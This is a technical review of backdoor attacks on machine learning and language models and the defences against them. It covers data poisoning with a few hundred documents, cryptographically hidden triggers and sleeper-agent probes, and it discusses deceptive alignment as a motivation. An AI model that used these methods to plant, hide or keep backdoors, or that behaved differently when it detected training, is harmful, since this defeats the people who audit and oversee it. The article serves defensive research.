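Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but failed with 100.

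Larger models normally train on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they planted backdoors during fine-tuning, even after increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

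These results show that an attacker's work in planting a backdoor stays about the same as models grow, but they give little evidence about how a defender's work in finding one changes. The researchers already knew the trigger and added it to test prompts to see whether the backdoor worked. The number of phrases a defender might have to try depends on the vocabulary and the length of the trigger, neither of which has to grow with the model.

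Poisoned documents are harder to find in a larger model's training data because they make up a smaller share of it. They accounted for about one token in 29,000 in the smallest model's data and one in 625,000 in the largest model's. Searching for the trigger in the finished model may not be easy either. In separate experiments with other backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a defender who guessed a similar phrase would seldom have exposed it.

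The experiments did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In one experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

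## Triggers hidden by cryptography

Scanners find planted triggers using clues such as similar inputs that also set off the backdoor, gradients that lead towards the trigger, or training text that the model has memorised. An attacker can avoid leaving these clues by using cryptography, which can make a backdoor easy to activate for whoever holds a secret key and practically impossible for everyone else.

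### A signature in the last bits

Software companies use digital signatures to prove that an update comes from them. A company uses a secret key to compute a signature for each file, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new file, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to use a digital signature scheme to build a backdoor into any classifier. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values of eight bits each. The attacker signs the first seven bits of all the values as one message, then writes the signature into the last bits. A 512-bit signature, a common length, takes up the last bits of 512 values and changes each by at most one brightness step, compared with the usual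 perturbation limit of eight.

The attacker adds a circuit to the network that uses the public key to check whether an input contains a valid signature. If it does, the circuit overrides the classifier and outputs the attacker's label. Otherwise the classifier works as before. An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so accuracy on clean images doesn't change.

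There are 2^512, or about 10^154, ways to fill those last bits, far fewer than the 10^3,780 variants of the picture that a gradient attack searches in seconds. But the circuit rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects random bits, so a search gets no sign that it is close.

The construction assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on these one-way functions. Each image needs its own signature, so someone who has seen many triggered images still can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

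### Undetectable, unelicitable and exclusive

A backdoor like this can be hard to find in three senses:

- It is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The test may have black-box or white-box access.
- It is unelicitable if no efficient search can find an input that sets it off.
- It is exclusive if nobody without the secret can get an equally strong effect by other means, such as an ordinary adversarial example.

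The signature backdoor is undetectable only under black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking circuit, so someone with the parameters may notice it. Even then, the backdoor is unelicitable, because triggering it would require forging a signature. That person could still use the circuit to recognise a triggered image. The circuit can be small, since some signature schemes need only four network layers to check a signature.

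Undetectability alone does not make a trigger hard to find. If an efficient search succeeded more often on backdoored models than on clean ones, it could be used to tell them apart. Undetectability therefore means that every efficient search succeeds about equally often on both, but that rate could be high. Most image classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find in a few gradient steps, so a secret key adds little to an attacker's power over them.

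The key is much more useful in a robust network. If a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, adding the signature circuit would give every input an adversarial example that only the key's owner could find. Every efficient attack without the key would fail, just as it would on the original network. An exact verifier would eventually find these adversarial examples, but one that always did so quickly could be used to forge signatures.

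Draguns and colleagues (2024) built unelicitable backdoors for language models by compiling cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). No efficient search can find the trigger, even with white-box access. The backdoor itself is not fully undetectable with that access, so an inspector might discover it without being able to find out what activates it.

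### A key hidden in random numbers

To make a backdoor undetectable under white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues hide it in numbers that are supposed to be random. They use random Fourier features, a method that gives a network one hidden layer of cosines:

output = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The method draws each list of weights gᵢ from a bell curve and never trains it. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

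The attacker chooses a secret key k and draws the lists gᵢ so that every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ·k is 3.5, the feature changes from cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π · 3.6) = −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

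The weights fall into evenly spaced bands along the direction of k, a pattern called Gaussian pancakes. In every other direction they look like ordinary random numbers. Someone who knew k would notice the bands immediately. Finding them without k is an instance of continuous learning with errors, which is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Much of the cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

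The attacker tampers only with the random number generator, so proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. However, the backdoor is easy to replicate, because anyone who has an image both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain k.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It makes the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction involving only a few inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA, and its hardness follows from the standard conjecture that a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph is hard to find. The guarantee is somewhat weaker here, because a test's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the network grows, but not as fast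 as cryptographers normally require.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary Python libraries. With 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key that changed 10 inputs, adding the key reversed 87% of answers, and a stricter setting raised this to 99.8%. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored network from a clean one. This shows the method is easy to carry out, but not that the backdoor is secure against detection in networks this small. As Collins and colleagues acknowledge, the hardness results apply as the dimensions grow, and nobody has shown that 64 or 128 inputs are enough.

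Their control experiment also reveals a problem with exclusivity, because adding a random fake key reversed 49% of answers. If different fake keys act independently, someone who tried five of them on an input would have about a 97% chance of reversing the model's answer at least once. Bogdanov and colleagues report a related weakness in the original construction and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding it. An efficient method that doesn't use the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key does.

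The backdoor built by Goldwasser and colleagues may be impossible to detect and still give its owner no power that others lack. They argued that their key changes the input far less than a natural adversarial example would, but they compared that change with the distance of about √d within which concentration of measure guarantees an adversarial example. This distance is only an upper limit, and the nearest adversarial example can be much closer.

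### Obfuscating the whole network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieves both white-box undetectability and non-replicability by applying indistinguishability obfuscation to the entire network. This technique rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. More precisely, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

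Hiding the backdoor behind a 3-SAT formula would not be enough, because worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that any particular formula is hard to solve. If the formula has a solution, there is a simple program with that solution hard-coded that can recognise the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that looks random. The attacker picks a secret seed s* and stores G(s*) in the network. The backdoor opens only if the input's last bits contain a seed s with G(s) = G(s*), together with a valid signature. The proof that nobody can detect it compares three networks:

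1. The clean network has no backdoor.
2. The second network has a backdoor, but stores a truly random string instead of G(s*). With seeds of 128 bits, at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings are outputs of G, so almost certainly no seed fits. The backdoor can never open, and the network behaves exactly like the clean one. Obfuscation therefore makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The third network stores G(s*), so its backdoor works. It differs from the second only in having a pseudorandom string instead of a random one, and no efficient test can detect that difference.

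The clean network and the one with the working backdoor are therefore indistinguishable too.

The same approach works for language models if the attacker can hide the seed in the wording of a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method for doing this exists. Their version for language models leaves out the signature, so the backdoor is replicable.

These results depend on comparing the backdoored network with honest networks that have also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that suppliers might obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets. But obfuscation is currently far too slow for real networks. It also turns the network into a logic circuit and back, and a buyer expecting an ordinary trained model would surely notice the difference.

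### A secret collision in a random layer

In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable and exclusive in a less artificial kind of network. Their backdoor produces collisions. Adding the secret vector z changes an input a lot but barely changes the output, so it can't change a label from "dog" to "cat". It could do harm in a system that compares images, for example, where an attacker could make two different pictures count as a match.

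The networks must satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix A and produces m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training leaves this layer unchanged.
- The later layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors. The ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is the distortion, β.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

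Each entry of z is 1 or −1. The attacker chooses z first and then adjusts every row of the matrix so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Suppose that n is 4, z is (1, −1, 1, 1), and a random row is (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.2). Their product is 0.9 + 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6/4 = 0.65 times z from the row gives

(0.25, 0.25, 0.45, −0.45),

whose product with z is exactly zero. (The real procedure leaves a tiny random remainder.) With more inputs, each entry needs a smaller adjustment, typically about 1/√n. For a 784-pixel image that is 0.036, while the entries themselves have a typical size of 1.

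The adjustment is hard to notice because a random matrix with many more inputs than outputs already has vectors like z. Multiplying a random row by a vector of 1s and −1s typically gives a number of size √n. The chance that it gives at most κ√n, for a small κ, is about 0.8κ. All m rows have to satisfy this at once, and there are 2^n possible vectors, so the expected number that work is

2^n · (0.8κ)^m.

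The expected number of collisions is about 1 when κ is near 2^(−n/m). If the planted collision is no closer than that, matrices generated without planting usually contain similar collisions by chance. The planting procedure is more likely to produce matrices with more of these collisions, but when n is much larger than m, the number varies little from one matrix to another.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove two bounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

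advantage of any test ≤ √(m/n)

and

strength of the backdoor ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones. The first bound holds even for tests with unlimited computing power. Strength is the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance the owner of z gets. The second bound assumes that lattice problems are hard. The table applies both formulas to a network with 10,000 inputs and no distortion (β = 1).

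| Outputs of first layer, m | Ratio n/m | Limit on a test's advantage | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.20 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10^27 |

A strength below 1 guarantees the owner nothing. More compression improves both bounds. Strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio, but the bound on a test's advantage shrinks much more slowly, and reducing it from 0.10 to 0.01 would take a ratio of 10,000. That bound is nearly the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves an advantage close to it.

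With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, collisions exist down to a κ of about 10^−30. The best known efficient algorithm reaches about 0.1. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get much below 0.01. Someone with unlimited time could find extremely close collisions by trying every vector, but honestly trained networks contain them too, so finding one would not prove that anybody had planted it.

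The condition on the later layers prevents outsiders from finding easier collisions there. It also rules out ordinary classifiers, which must compress their data again to produce a few label scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. A simple classifier that used those lists was about 89% accurate. The owner of the secret could visibly alter a picture of an ankle boot and still get an output much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot would produce. But the first layer compressed its input only about threefold, from 784 numbers to 256, and the formula guarantees no advantage at that ratio.

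They also tested how well four algorithms could find collisions in a single random layer. The table compares three of the algorithms with the planted vector on layers with 100 inputs. Smaller numbers mean closer collisions.

| Outputs | Planted vector | Changing one input | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
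| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the strength at roughly 10^9. It is between 2 × 10^8 and 4 × 10^8 when measured against the best algorithm in each row. Both estimates far exceed what the theorem guarantees for layers of this size.

The extra strength requires giving up the statistical guarantee. By the count above, fewer than one in 10^60 random matrices with 100 inputs and 10 outputs would contain such a close collision by chance, so an inspector with unlimited time could tell that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they have no proof. A standard check found nothing unusual in the rows of one of the matrices.

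The fourth algorithm, LLL, searches for short vectors in lattices. It limits how close a collision the planter can hide, because a close enough collision stands out from all the alternatives and LLL finds it. In tests with up to 50 inputs and three outputs for every ten inputs, LLL missed the planted vector as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger layers.

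An honest developer could use the same secret to prove ownership of a model by revealing z. Anyone could then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

### Computational limits that nobody planted

Cryptographic hardness can also affect adversarial examples in networks that nobody has tampered with. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct a classification task for which a robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it (*Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, 2018). A simple linear method quickly learns to classify ordinary inputs correctly. But no efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns from averages over the data can find a robust classifier.

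In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthen the result. They construct a task for which some classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs, but a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can learn such a classifier. For tasks like these, every classifier anyone can feasibly train will have adversarial examples. Neither paper shows that recognising photographs is such a task.

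Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that checks a digital signature attached to each genuine input. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker who alters an input would need to forge a matching signature, so attackers with limited computing power succeed much less often than unlimited ones. The paper also shows that a gap of this kind requires some computationally hard problem. Photographs don't normally come with signatures, however, and it is not known whether natural tasks have a similar gap.

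### Whether practical networks can hide such secrets

Ordinary trained networks don't contain signature checkers, obfuscated circuits or frozen random layers. This is a good reason to doubt that cryptography explains why scanners fail on most backdoored models. It is a weaker reason to trust a supplier, who can choose the network's structure. A supplier can attach a signature checker to any classifier, and customers who can only send queries can't detect it.

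For customers who receive the parameters, the objection is stronger, but two papers from May 2026 try to answer it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an ordinary trained image classifier and change only its last, fully connected layers. In each of these layers, they alter some columns of weights:

new column = old column + random noise + ξ · s.

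Here s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random multiplier. The attacker optimises a faint trigger that pushes an image's features along s, and the altered layers pass this signal on to the target label. Distinguishing these columns from columns of pure noise is again a sparse PCA problem.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three trigger-reconstruction methods, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

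The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process produces such noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector must accept it as clean. That is reasonable if the detector has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, but a cautious buyer could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights.

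The backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which could also give it away. If the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, a buyer who knew the original's accuracy could detect the larger drops with an ordinary test set. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it describes what happens as the layers become very wide.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart, rather than adding noise. They then optimise a trigger that pushes images of one class along that direction. Because the direction is not random, the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't apply, and an inspector could estimate the direction from the network itself. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that detection is infeasible.

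In tests on 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes, the triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. This is only weak evidence that cryptography hid the backdoors, because the triggers were for a single source class, and Neural Cleanse's usual search isn't designed to find such triggers.

The backdoor's advantage over an ordinary adversarial attack also varied widely. In one vision transformer, the trigger that caused one type of blood cell to be classified as another worked on 89% of images when the model had the backdoor and on none when it didn't. But a trigger that caused cars to be classified as trucks worked on 95% of images with the backdoor and 91% without it, so an attacker could have achieved almost the same effect on the clean model.

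## Recognising or disabling a trigger without searching for it

A defender can protect a model from a trigger without searching for it, either by recognising the trigger when it arrives in an input or by changing the model so that the trigger stops working. This can be much easier than searching. For example, the signature backdoor's triggers are infeasible to find without the key, but anyone who has the network's parameters can easily recognise them. A search may have to cover every possible input, while a monitor only has to check each input the model receives, and an attacker can't use a backdoor without submitting an input that sets it off.

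### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models trigger recognition as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f.
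2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. Either way, the defender sees the function's full description and can run it on further random inputs.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the backdoored one.

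Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method wins nearly always, whatever the attacker does.

The order of the first two moves is crucial. One example is the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one 20-bit string and 0 on the other million or so, with all strings equally likely. If the attacker has to choose f first, its special string is almost certainly not x*, so f answers 0 at x*. Only the function whose special string is x* answers 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function answers 1 on the given input, and will lose about one game in a million.

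Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker can then make x* the special string of f and give f* a random one, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it gets a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input. The two cases look identical, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can't do better than guessing.

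Drawing the trigger at random is a realistic assumption for an attacker who must be able to corrupt any input, such as the record of any customer who pays. It is less realistic for an attacker who plants an odd phrase of their own choosing.

### How rare the backdoor has to be

With unlimited computation, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 above this cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer to a single number but can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Linear classifiers with n inputs have a VC dimension of n + 1.

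For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that

1 − 15dε ≤ best possible chance of winning ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that neither bound drops below one half. Defence therefore works reliably exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. For d = 10, the bounds are:

| Share of inputs affected, ε | Defender can guarantee | No defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
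| 1% | 50% | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99.55% |
| 0.01% | 98.5% | 99.955% |

The defender learns to predict the function's correct answer and compares the prediction with the answer the function gives. In the last row, the defender runs the suspect function on 2,000 random inputs and predicts the answer for the input in hand from those results alone. The chance that the backdoor affects any of the 2,000 is at most 20%. If it affects none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh sets of random inputs and takes a majority vote, so that the minority of sets affected by the backdoor don't change the result. If the result differs from the function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

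The upper bound comes from an attacker who uses ten inputs to which the class can give any pattern of answers. Nine of them have probability ε each. The attacker picks the honest answers at random, then flips the answer at x*. Since the other answers give no information about that one, the defender can only guess whenever it is given one of the nine inputs.

A rarer trigger is harder to find by guessing, but rarity helps the defender here because a rare backdoor hardly disturbs the samples. For complicated function classes, the backdoor must still be very rare. A linear classifier with 3,072 input features has a VC dimension of 3,073, so guaranteeing 98.5% requires a backdoor that affects fewer than about one input in three million. A phrase of several random tokens could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

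### When the defender's computing power is limited

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. But if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead, and the defence then runs in polynomial time.

The reverse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. The proof assumes that every algorithm has access to a shared table of random answers. Without that table, the result is a conjecture.

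If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts with an honest function that uses a secret key to assign each input a 0 or 1 that looks random. The attacker then "punctures" the key at the trigger x*, producing a key that works for every other input but gives no information about the right answer for x*. The backdoored circuit contains this punctured key and a wrong answer for x*. Obfuscation hides the fact that the circuit treats x* differently, and even a defender who discovered this couldn't tell whether the stored answer was right. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because the backdoor changes the answer for only one input.

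Small decision trees, at the other extreme, are easy to defend, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that trees have at most 100 leaves and the defender wants to win 95% of the time. The defender only needs to run the tree once on the given input and reject the input if the path tests 11 or more different bits.

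An honest tree seldom fails this check. A leaf behind 11 tests receives one random input in 2,048, so even 100 such leaves receive less than 5% of inputs. A backdoored tree f* disagrees with f on every input that follows both the path x* takes in f and the path it takes in f*. If each path tests 10 bits, at least one input in 2^20 (about a million) follows both. When ε is below one in four million, the two paths must test at least 22 bits between them. The path in f rarely tests more than 10, so the path in f* usually tests at least 12, and the defender rejects.

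This defence examines only how the function computes one answer, without learning anything else about the function. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and hope to extend the idea to other classes, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual internal activity isn't always enough. Read's backdoored formula differs from a simple one on a single input. Written plainly, it has a part that is active only on extremely rare inputs. Read rearranged the formula so that on random inputs every gate receives each combination of its input values at least an eighth of the time, and no gate looks unusual on the trigger.

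The motivation for this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. Learning a replacement function may not help in that case, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. The inputs on which the system misbehaves would also not be chosen at random.

### Cleaning the answer instead of judging the input

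Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, also defend against backdoors without recognising the trigger. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58 reliably, we can draw a random number, such as 64, and use the program to compute 27 + 64 = 91 and 58 − 64 = 94. We then use it to add 91 and 94, which gives the correct answer, 85. All three results are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat this with about a hundred random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time, even if the program is always wrong on 27 + 58 itself.

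Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number. They assume that the true labels are close to a linear function of the input and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To get a clean answer for an input x*, the defender draws two random points on a line with x*, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. An accurate model is nearly right at most such points. The defender draws a straight line through the model's answers at the two points, extends it to x* to get an estimate, repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the estimates.

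The method works even if the attacker chooses x* and corrupts the model's answers all around it. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, fails in this case because it averages the model's answers at points close to the input, and someone who supplies the model can corrupt all of those answers with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

The number of queries doesn't grow with n. The defender also needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples. But the method needs a very accurate model. In high dimensions, nearly all of the region's volume lies close to its edge, so the two points can be about n times closer to each other than to x*. Extending the line to x* then magnifies the model's errors about n times. When n is 100, guaranteeing an answer within one unit requires a model accurate to 1/2,000 of a unit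 on most inputs. The method also works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster.

For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, Goldwasser and colleagues can clean an entire model. Their algorithm queries the model to find which input patterns matter most, then measures each pattern's importance again on fresh, correctly labelled data. The attacker can't hide a strong pattern without making the model noticeably less accurate.

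All these methods assume that the true labels have a simple structure, which the attacker doesn't control. They assume nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the defender can test. Christiano and colleagues give the attacker nearly the opposite powers, letting it pick the task but not the input. Nobody has shown that photographs or text have the structure that cleaning requires. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that cleaning methods could eventually work on real systems.

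### Probes and steering

Activations can reveal a trigger in real language models, as Anthropic showed with its sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers asked a model general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and supplied the answer "yes" in one copy of each prompt and "no" in the other. The difference in activations gave a direction, and a linear probe scored new prompts by where their activations fell along it. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

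The questions contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, and the same ones worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. The method does assume that the model represents its upcoming misbehaviour along a simple direction. Anthropic found that these models did so very clearly, but an attacker might train a model not to. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. In its tests, some techniques could flag tampered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

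Even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that even a large set of example prompts may include nothing like the unknown trigger. It therefore analyses the model's parameters instead of relying on examples of suspicious activations.

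A direction that reveals a trigger may not disable it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering vectors to disable the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The vectors they built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to written answers.

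*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The study applied sparse autoencoders to the language-switching triggers of the Gaperon models. Many of the features recognised the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the model's subsequent behaviour. With one autoencoder design, the best features separated triggered prompts from others perfectly, and disabling selected features cut switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. A second design's features detected the trigger equally well, but disabling them cut switching by at most 6 points. Both experiments required knowing the trigger.

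Steering may still work with a better choice of direction. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) compare pairs of prompts that contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, even when the backdoor affects both prompts. They report that steering along the resulting directions defends effectively against several attacks. The method assumes that the harmless part of the activations can be separated from the backdoor's effect.

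### Unlearning triggers that nobody has found

A defender can also retrain the model to ignore triggers, instead of correcting the activations on every run. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested whether unlearning a known trigger also disables unknown ones. The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

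To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" trigger barely affected it. The same amount of training without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so additional training alone doesn't explain the effect.

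The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove by unlearning other kinds of backdoor, and usually survived almost intact. The Microsoft scanner works best on fixed responses, so unlearning could complement it.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each part of the network changed during unlearning. Removing one backdoor disabled a second when it changed the network in much the same way as removing the second directly. They propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker has planted. This would work only if the attacker's backdoor resembled the developers'. All eight triggers had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. An attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires quite different changes to the network.

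*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, describes a way to remove a backdoor without the trigger or a clean copy of the model. Researchers plant different backdoors in several copies of the suspect model and compare the changes with those in control copies. They then suppress the components that the planted backdoors share and briefly retrain the model on ordinary tasks. In tests, this removed backdoors that altered answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code. The method assumes that the unknown backdoor relies on the same components as the planted ones.

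Antipov also describes a precaution for developers who train on data they don't trust. They add several separate blocks to the network and direct any malicious behaviour into one of them, which they switch off before using the model. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The method requires control over training, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.
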